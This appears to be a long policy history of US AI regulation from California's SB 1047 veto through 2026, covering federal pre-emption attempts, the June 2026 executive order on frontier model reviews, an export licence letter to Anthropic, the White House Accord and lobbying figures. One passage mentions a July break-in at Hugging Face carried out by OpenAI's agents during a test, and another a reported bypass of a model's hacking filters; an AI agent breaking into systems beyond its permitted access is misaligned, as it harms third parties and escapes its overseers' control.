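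Both sides appealed to Newsom. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked him to veto the bill and, like OpenAI, cited Lofgren's opposition, which was useful to business groups because she and Newsom belonged to the same party. Elon Musk, whose company xAI might well have had to comply, had said in August that California should probably pass the bill. A group of current and former employees of the leading laboratories, including some whose employers opposed the bill, asked Newsom to sign it.

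In his veto message, Newsom (2024) rejected OpenAI's main argument. He disagreed with people who thought California had no role in regulating threats to national security, and said that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe to act.

He objected to the bill's design. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wanted rules that were based more firmly on evidence and could keep pace with the technology.

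The point about small models has some merit. Wiener could have copied the much lower threshold that Biden's order set for models trained on biological data. But a law that covered small models more generally would have imposed costs on the start-ups that opponents said they wanted to protect. The bill also provided for a yearly review of the compute threshold to keep up with the technology, though the fixed $100 million test limited what a review could achieve.

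Senator Scott Wiener said that Governor Newsom's veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he added that he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to amend the text. His complaint is reasonable, given how much he had changed the bill for Anthropic and others.

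Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, another sponsor of the bill, blamed the veto on the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". The industry had lobbied hard, and Newsom opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But Olle did not say who had persuaded him or how, and the message is mixed evidence for her claim. Newsom made an argument similar to the industry's case for regulating uses of AI, but he rejected the case for leaving regulation to the federal government. He also objected that the bill would not cover small models, a complaint that Andreessen Horowitz and the start-ups had no reason to make.

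After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a framework for frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Li, who had opposed the bill, helped lead the group.

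## The attempt to override state AI laws, 2025 and 2026

In 2024, OpenAI told California that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. In 2025, it and other companies asked the new administration, and then Congress, to stop states from making such rules.

### What the companies asked the White House for

In February 2025 the White House science office invited comments on an AI Action Plan. It received 8,755, and the law firm Mintz (2025) listed pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state laws, among the main issues.

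OpenAI (2025) made the most direct request. It counted 781 AI-related bills proposed in the states since January and suggested that companies share information about their models with the federal government "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". In return, participating companies would get protection from liability, including pre-emption of state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI's example of such a rule was SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had already vetoed. The proposal's section on regulation included no binding duties for developers, although Sam Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency less than two years earlier.

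Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center said the proposal "confuses me a little bit". OpenAI had offered no national framework to replace the state laws, according to a Verge report copied by The Verge Today (2025).

According to TechTarget, Google also targeted state laws and argued that a developer should not be held responsible when other people misuse its model. Google wanted export controls that protected national security but still let American companies sell AI services abroad. OpenAI wanted to keep the Biden administration's system of sorting countries into three tiers, but with many more countries in the top tier and no caps on the computing power they could buy.

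Anthropic instead asked for tighter controls on chip exports and for government testing of models for national security risks, Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*. A summary posted on an effective altruism forum, *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, lists the submission's other subjects as laboratory security, energy, government use of AI and the economic effects of AI, and does not list state laws.

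Meta and Andreessen Horowitz sided with OpenAI. By August, Meta, OpenAI and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to block state rules, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Investor.bg. Matt Perault, who runs AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, told Bloomberg he hoped lawmakers would regulate the use of AI instead of its development.

The White House published its plan in July 2025. The table compares the main requests with the plan and with the administration's other actions around that time.

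| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google: override state laws | A non-binding instruction to keep federal AI money from states with overly restrictive rules |
| OpenAI: protection from liability | Not in the plan |
| OpenAI: voluntary testing through one federal office | Largely granted, through the renamed testing centre, CAISI |
| OpenAI: keep the three tiers but loosen them | The administration had scrapped the whole system in May |
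| Anthropic: stronger government testing | Largely granted |
| Anthropic: tighter chip controls | Reversed in December 2025, when the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers |
| Anthropic and Google: more energy for data centres | Granted, through faster permits |

Bloomberg reported that the companies had successfully pushed White House advisers to include the funding condition. This is better evidence of influence than a similarity between the companies' requests and the policy. But the condition fell far short of overriding state laws, and OpenAI had conceded in a footnote to its submission that doing so would take an act of Congress.

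Anthropic said many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own submission, but its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* still called strict export controls and transparency standards for developers "crucial next steps". The company lost the argument over chips to Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied Trump for months, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

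### How pre-emption works, and the ten-year moratorium

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can name the state laws it wants to override. If it doesn't, a court may still find that a state law is overridden, either because a company cannot obey both it and the federal law or because Congress meant only federal law to govern that field.

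Congress also decides whether its own rule is a ceiling, which voids stricter state rules, or a floor, which leaves them in force. Suppose federal law gives developers 15 days to report an accident and a state gives them three. The developer has 15 days if the federal rule is a ceiling and three if it is a floor.

The first attempt in Congress would have blocked state AI regulation without setting a federal rule. In the spring of 2025 Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to the tax and spending bill that Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. Ted Cruz's version in the Senate would have taken funding away from states that enforced AI rules, according to *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, through an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican.

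The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium after a compromise with Blackburn collapsed. In September he said that his idea was "not at all dead". Trump then asked Congress to attach a moratorium to the annual defence bill, but this attempt also failed. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) described a split among Republicans. Cruz argued that a single standard would help the country compete with China, while Josh Hawley and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, saw the moratorium as a gift to large technology companies.

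### The executive order and the courts

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order relied on lawsuits and funding conditions because he could not void state laws by decree. It told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to the money left in a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme after the networks had been paid for. The Commerce Department was due to identify such laws by 11 March 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

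The Justice Department created the task force on 9 January. One of its legal theories was that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. Courts have long held that the Constitution limits a state's power to burden trade with other states, even where Congress has passed no law. The department could therefore use this theory to block state AI laws without an act of Congress, but only if judges accepted it for each law in turn.

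The first test was in Colorado, where a 2024 law required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in areas such as hiring and health care. Elon Musk's xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) sets out their arguments. xAI said the law would violate the right to free speech by forcing it to change its model Grok's answers, and would apply to AI systems anywhere that affected even one Colorado resident. The department said the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity.

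No judge ruled on the merits of the lawsuit. On 27 April a magistrate suspended enforcement at the request of both xAI and the state, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026). On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based on giving people notice, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The rewrite was partly a response to pressure from the Trump administration, according to National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). The lawsuit was probably not the only cause either, since Polis's working group had proposed a narrower law and legislators had tried to revise the original in earlier sessions.

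In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) noted that Colorado had by then repealed the law the proposal mentioned.

xAI did worse in Minnesota, which had banned AI tools that make realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs. The company sued five days before the law took effect on 1 August, and the Justice Department again backed it. On 4 September a federal judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. xAI appealed the same day, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The ruling left the free speech question largely open.

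In the autumn the Justice Department merged the litigation task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force with a much broader job, including prosecuting criminals who misuse AI. The new task force took over the old one's staff and open cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Neither lawsuit had tested a state safety law for frontier models, the kind of law OpenAI had complained about in March 2025.

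### The states legislate anyway

California passed the first such law in September 2025. SB 53, Scott Wiener's successor to SB 1047, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, who must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December, after legislators had agreed to rewrite much of it to resemble SB 53.

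| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Core duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and report serious incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
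| What legislators gave up | Yearly outside audits from 2030 | A ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and fines of up to $10 million and $30 million |

Illinois followed with SB 315. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, grouped it with California's and New York's laws as a frontier safety law.

California enacted SB 813 in 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. As introduced in 2025, the bill let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and gave developers with a certificate some protection if they were sued over harm. The 2025 version of a related bill, AB 1405, required AI auditors to enrol with the state and gave the public a way to report their misconduct. Both bills address a weakness of SB 53, which has developers write their own frameworks but does not require an outsider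 to confirm that they follow them.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI did not, and asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with a federal agency. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke well of the final RAISE Act, although a super PAC whose donors included OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman had campaigned against its sponsor, Alex Bores.

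The new laws got a friendlier reception than SB 1047, largely because they would cost companies less. The largest developers had already promised at Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, so the laws mostly required them to keep publishing these and to be truthful about them. Developers could still set their own risk thresholds. The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company required to publish a framework. A lawsuit after a catastrophe has no such limit, and the company cannot know in advance what a jury will count as reasonable care.

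A disclosure law also binds competitors, so a company that intends to publish anyway benefits because its rivals can't save money by withholding safety information. Anthropic argued that without such a law, developers under commercial pressure might publish less about safety.

Anthropic's 2024 proposal to California centered on liability after a disaster as a deterrent, yet the company later endorsed SB 53, which created no new liability of that kind. A simple dislike of liability therefore does not easily explain its change of position. Anthropic presumably endorsed the bill because it valued the transparency requirements and had no better bill to support.

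### Is a patchwork of state laws costly?

The industry's case against state laws is that following many different rules is expensive. In November 2025, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Around $561 billion of this was extra tax revenue that it expected from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate is more a forecast of economic growth than a measurement of compliance costs. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

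The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131, or about 12 per cent, became law. OpenAI's count of 781 proposed bills was therefore a poor guide to how many rules companies would have to follow. But 131 new laws in a year is a lot for a small business with customers in every state.

Matt Schruers, the association's president, gave a more convincing example at a debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it. States may also define AI products differently. These difficulties are real, but they come from rules about products. The frontier laws apply to a handful of very rich companies and were written to resemble one another. For example, a developer that can report an incident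 to New York within 72 hours can easily meet California's 15-day deadline.

Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied in December 2025 that there was no evidence that AI companies could not comply with existing state laws. He also said there was no single federal standard on offer, only different, overlapping proposals. The record of 2025 supports him on this second point, since both OpenAI's submission and the moratorium would have removed state laws without putting a binding federal safety rule in their place.

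On 20 March 2026, the White House came closer to making an offer when it released a framework for legislation. States would have remained free to protect children, prevent fraud and decide where data centres go, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). But they could not have regulated AI development, or penalised developers when someone else used a model to break the law. The limit on penalties would have given companies much of the liability protection missing from the 2025 plan. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said the framework lacked "strong accountability for AI companies", according to WTOP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). Blackburn's own draft overrode state laws only where they conflicted with it.

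### A federal rule in exchange

On 4 June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft that did offer binding rules. For three years, states could not regulate how developers build AI models, but they could still regulate how people use them. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the draft would also establish CAISI in law and give it $300 million over three years.

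The draft borrowed heavily from California's SB 53, including its revenue threshold, its deadlines for reporting incidents and its definition of a catastrophe (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage). It also restored the requirement for outside audits that California had dropped, which made it stricter on frontier safety than the state rules it would replace.

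Labour unions, consumer groups and a House Democratic commission rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Trahan's office acknowledged that the draft would override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on marking AI-generated content. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah with his own frontier safety bill, objected to the freeze, calling three years "a lifetime in AI".

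The sponsors split the draft into separate bills. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. It would bar states from placing new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. In September Obernolte said he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

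State officials continued to resist. On 24 September, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to require safety testing and incident reporting without pre-empting state laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). Republican-led Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman, and in September its attorney general asked a court to stop the company from developing new models without safety guardrails (Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*).

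In the November elections, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate for the Congress that meets in January 2027. After that win, on 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version of the FRONTIER Act that would set a minimum standard for state laws instead of a maximum, so stricter state laws would survive. It would also make developers disclose when AI systems help to build their successors. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

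A federal floor would give the companies much less than they asked for in 2025, because the strictest state could still set the standard they have to meet. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) also raised the problem of who would decide whether a state's law is more protective than the federal one. The bill would also need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate and overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of both houses. As of early December 2026, Congress had not overridden any state AI law, and no court had struck one down at the task force's request.

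## Federal intervention in model releases, 2026

While Justice Department lawyers fought state AI laws in court, other parts of the Trump administration began to intervene in how companies released new models. Trump had promised less regulation, and he still opposed licences. But in 2026 his officials forced a frontier model off the market, asked developers for advance access to others, and signed a list of safety promises with six companies.

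### Mythos Preview and a divided White House

The change began with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which in April became the first model to complete the British institute's simulated attack on a computer network. Anthropic did not release it to the public because hackers could have used its skill at finding software flaws to attack banks, hospitals and governments. That month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting to make sure banks knew of the danger, according to an Associated Press story that LatestLY published as *Trump Calls off Plans to Sign Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*. Mondaq names OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as a second model that changed the administration's thinking.

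Cybersecurity gave officials a reason to act without accepting the wider case for AI regulation. A bank that learns early what a new model can do has time to fix its software before criminals get the model.

Officials disagreed about how much to ask of the companies. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Bessent's faction took the risk seriously and wanted an executive order. Some officials publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Semafor reported that officials at the National Economic Council and members of the vice president's staff leaned the other way. *Trump's AI Agenda Collides With Reality* (Schwartz) attributes the conflict to staff turnover and turf battles as well as clashing views.

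Trump's supporters were also split. Days before the planned signing, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 others from the MAGA movement urged him to require testing of advanced models.

### The draft of 21 May

The White House worked on the order for weeks, and officials met privately with executives of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to The Daily Beast, citing Politico. Companies received a draft late on Tuesday 19 May, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. On Wednesday the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the following afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some guests were already on their way.

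Most of the draft dealt with the government's own computer networks. The contested part was a voluntary scheme under which developers could show the government their most capable models early. Some press reports gave the review period as at least 90 days, but Lennett quoted the draft as saying "up to 90 days", so a company could have complied by offering a week. The draft counted the period back from the day a developer shared the model with other trusted partners, which usually happens before public release.

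Frazier and Rozenshtein conceded that a developer who took part in the reviews would still ship later than one who did not. They also cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who doubted that CAISI, the federal testing centre, had enough capacity. Developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, CAISI would have had about six models under review at any time if each review took the full 90 days, and about two if each took 30 days.

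In Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), an industry source also warned that a developer that had given Washington a model might be unable to share it with allied governments that wanted to test it themselves. The White House later confirmed this concern when it reportedly asked in September that new models be kept from British testers.

### Who called the president?

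David Sacks, a venture capitalist, had been Trump's AI and crypto czar until he stepped down in late March, and he continued to advise the White House. His part in the cancellation is the best-supported piece of the story. Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026), in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*, reported for Politico that the postponement followed his intervention. Officials had thought that Sacks backed the order. He began to raise doubts the night before the ceremony, then telephoned Trump on Thursday morning without warning the staff, according to a comparison of the press accounts by Pigman (2026), in *Who killed Trump's AI order?*

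Reports conflicted on when Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg spoke with Trump. Axios reported that both men, like Sacks, had spoken with him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, which would put their calls before the cancellation. The Washington Post, citing three anonymous people, reported that technology leaders had warned Trump against the order. One of those people said the calls with Musk and Zuckerberg took place on Thursday afternoon. By then, according to the Post, Trump had postponed the signing but had not yet told his staff that the order could not go ahead.

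Musk replied that he still did not know what was in the order and that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign". Meta said Zuckerberg had also spoken to Trump only after that decision.

The later timeline nearly reconciles these accounts. If it is right, Sacks got the ceremony cancelled, and the other two men could truthfully say they called after the decision. They may still have helped turn a postponement into a rewrite. Semafor, which had its own sources, credited all three with persuading the White House. Fortune (2026) described one last-minute campaign by all three, a simpler account than the evidence supports.

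An unnamed source told Axios that the order was "just something doomers wanted", a mocking term for people who fear an AI catastrophe. Lennett later attributed the remark to Sacks, though Axios had not identified him as the speaker. The same source said that Trump "just hates regulation", so the callers may not have had to push him hard. Trump told reporters that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

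Sacks and the technology leaders argued that a voluntary system could become compulsory in practice, with companies waiting for officials' approval. Earlier in May, Sacks had said on his podcast that government approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because companies were already keeping models like Mythos from the public.

AI companies disagreed about the order. Fortune reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured the voluntary reviews. The two companies already let CAISI test their models, so the order would have changed little for them. Other companies, which Pigman does not name, wanted to cut the 90 days to 14. Semafor reported that OpenAI was seeking state-level regulation with White House approval, despite Trump's campaign against state AI laws.

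### The order of 2 June

Trump approved a revised text after a White House meeting on the evening of Monday 1 June and signed it the next day, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the official wording. Agencies had 60 days to design a framework with these steps:

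1. A developer asks the government whether a model still under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, with the help of a classified benchmark of hacking ability.
2. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and utilities, can strengthen their defences first.

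A developer can decline all of these steps. One that takes part may still learn little about the standard, because the benchmark is secret.

Almost the only substantive change after the cancelled ceremony was that the review period became 60 days shorter. The companies that had asked for 14 days did not get them. A source told Axios (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026) that Sacks had secured the shorter period and had kept the framework voluntary when others wanted to make it mandatory. The May draft had also been voluntary, however, and had contained nearly the same sentence about licensing, which Axios credited to Sacks and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council.

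Sacks said that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). The order's text is narrower, providing that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials could not use that section to create a licence, but the provision did not affect any powers they had under other laws.

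Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said it was voluntary in name only and feared that officials would use such open-ended orders to gain control over how companies develop AI.

### The letter to Anthropic

Within ten days the government had imposed a licence requirement on two models. On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. The public could use Fable 5, which had safeguards against certain hacking tasks. Anthropic limited Mythos 5, which lacked some of those safeguards, to a much smaller group of customers. The launch weakened the argument Sacks had made in May, because anyone could now use a Mythos-class model, and only its safeguards kept the public from using its hacking capabilities.

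An American company soon told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the filters, according to press reports cited in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The bypass would have let users find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) instead attributes the discovery to officials.

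On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic, because export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner in the country as an export. Anthropic said it could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

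Chen (2026) reported in *Anthropic is complying with a government order* that Anthropic obeyed the order but said the government's reasoning was wrong. The company called the weakness narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the company lost the use of its two newest models without being able to check the evidence against them.

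On 26 June, Lutnick relaxed the controls with a second letter, which let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Anthropic said the approved partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than a filter that anybody could try to defeat.

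Also on 26 June, another developer announced that it had shown the government what its new models could do and, at the government's request, would release them first to a "small group of trusted partners". Mondaq does not name the company, but the description fits OpenAI and its GPT-5.6 models. The developer had told the government who the partners were. It called the arrangement a "short-term step" and expected to make the models more widely available within weeks. It also said it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

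### One company at a time

The government used three methods in June, and they differed in whom they bound and how firmly.

| | Executive order | Letter to Anthropic | Request to the second developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | Any developer that chooses to take part | One company | One company |
| Legal force | None on developers | Licence requirement under export law | None |
| Effect on release | Up to 30 days of government access before trusted partners get the model | Both models off for all users, with Mythos 5 back for approved partners after two weeks | Trusted partners first, then a wider release |

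Lutnick cited two powers in his first letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A Commerce Department regulation also lets officials tell a particular company that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia. Export lawyers call this notice an "is-informed letter".

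Applying these powers to a chatbot was new. According to a Mondaq article, there was no known earlier case in which the department had treated access to a model as an export. Brian Egan, a former State Department legal adviser, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The second ground looks especially strained for a restriction this wide, since it covered people with no obvious link to Chinese military intelligence, such as a Canadian engineer on Anthropic's staff.

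Companies can read a general rule before they build a model, critics can debate it in public, and it applies to every company that meets its conditions. A letter applies only to the company that receives it, so rivals with equally capable models may keep selling them, though they have to guess what would bring them a letter. Officials can also withdraw or loosen a letter without explaining the decision to anyone else.

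The main advantage of a letter is speed. Lutnick acted three days after the launch, whereas the agencies had 60 days just to design the voluntary framework. If a filter has failed and criminals may already be using the model, a rule that takes months to write would come too late. But the need for speed justifies control by letter only for the first few days or weeks, and the government could replace the letter with a published rule once the emergency is over.

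Letters also affect companies that never receive one. The second developer was legally free to refuse the government's request, but Anthropic's experience two weeks earlier had shown what officials could do to a launch. This supports Thierer's doubt about how voluntary the system was. It also makes a developer's public praise for cooperation with the administration weak evidence of what the developer wants, because any company that needs officials' goodwill for its next launch has a reason to offer such praise.

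Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without a settled process the government would improvise under pressure. They quoted Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, who called access arranged through back channels "opaque and essentially lawless". The framework under Trump's order was not due until 1 August, too late to test whether a settled process would have prevented the June letter.

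On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with the industry the next day. The official would not say what it contained, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Developers could learn its terms at the meeting, but outsiders could not tell whether it resolved any of June's problems.

### From model releases to company controls

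The June measures all concerned what users might do with a model after release. They offered little protection against accidents like the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test. Preventing such accidents depends on how a developer supervises its own systems.

The administration considered handing part of that job to a self-regulatory organisation of leading developers. It circulated a draft executive order for one, but the plan stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers, can fine its members and expel them from the business. A similar body for AI could have had more power over developers than CAISI, which relies on their agreement.

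On 29 September Trump settled for a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Zuckerberg, who had reportedly helped stop the May order, proposed it to Trump at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it, according to reports summarised in *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). The Israeli news site Ynet reported that Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Zuckerberg and Musk. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

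Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls** to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. **An internal team** that checks whether these controls work and sees that problems get fixed.
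3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from both the internal team and the outside auditor.

The first item covers accidents like the one at Hugging Face, which neither the June order nor the export letters had addressed. The third item goes further than the voluntary information-sharing OpenAI proposed to the White House in 2025.

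Trump called the Accord "morally binding". According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, it has no legal force, no penalties and no agency in charge of compliance. The law firm's analysis still found the outside audits promising. Detailed technical rules can go out of date quickly, and an audit at least has someone other than the managers judge their controls.

Mondaq also compares the AI audits to financial audits, but the AI audits lack the published standards against which accountants check a company's books and the legal penalties for false accounts. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, noted that the signatories had no common auditor and no agreed method of testing. The signatories promised to meet regularly and develop standards themselves. Until they do, one company's auditor might attack its models for weeks while another's only reads its policy documents, and both companies could claim to have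 complied.

The four controls give the public less information than the companies promised President Biden in 2023. The signatories agreed then to publish a report on each significant new model, whereas the Accord's auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. Voluntary promises can also lose force when the president who obtained them leaves office. After Trump's election in 2024, a reporter asked all 16 signatories of the earlier commitments whether they would keep them. Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

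The signatories agreed that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Congress already had a stricter proposal, Trahan and Obernolte's June draft, which would have required outside audits.

On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allowed, and to propose a federal definition of the new term within 60 days. The definition could matter more than the name change if later rules depend on it. Researchers have usually reserved "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a law that used the word that way might not cover any product then on sale.

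### The deadlines of 3 December

Members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December and published the first dates for carrying out the Accord, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). SpaceX replaced xAI on the list of companies.

By 31 December 2026 each company was to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it would implement its internal controls. By 31 January 2027 it was to have minimum standards for those controls in place. An auditor hired in December could therefore spend its first month without the standards it was supposed to apply. A company might reasonably want the auditor's advice while writing them, but the auditor would then be judging rules it had helped design.

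The White House did not announce a penalty for missing either date. It used softer language for the board committees, saying the companies "will aim to" convene them by the end of January to review compliance with the Accord.

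## Lobbying and election spending, 2023 to 2026

Phone calls from technology executives to the president, like those around the cancelled order of May 2026, usually don't appear in lobbying records. Money is easier to trace because companies file lobbying disclosures and political committees report what they raise and spend.

The specialist AI developers spent almost nothing on lobbying at first. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reported that Anthropic registered to lobby for the first time that year and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter, about a hundredth of Meta's $5.1 million. Three years later Anthropic was spending more than $2 million a quarter.

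### Federal lobbying by six companies

The amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.26 | 1.76 | 2.99 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.53 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 to 0.28 | 0.72 | under 3.53 | 1.6 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| Nvidia | about 0.6 | 0.64 | 4.95 | 1.3 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
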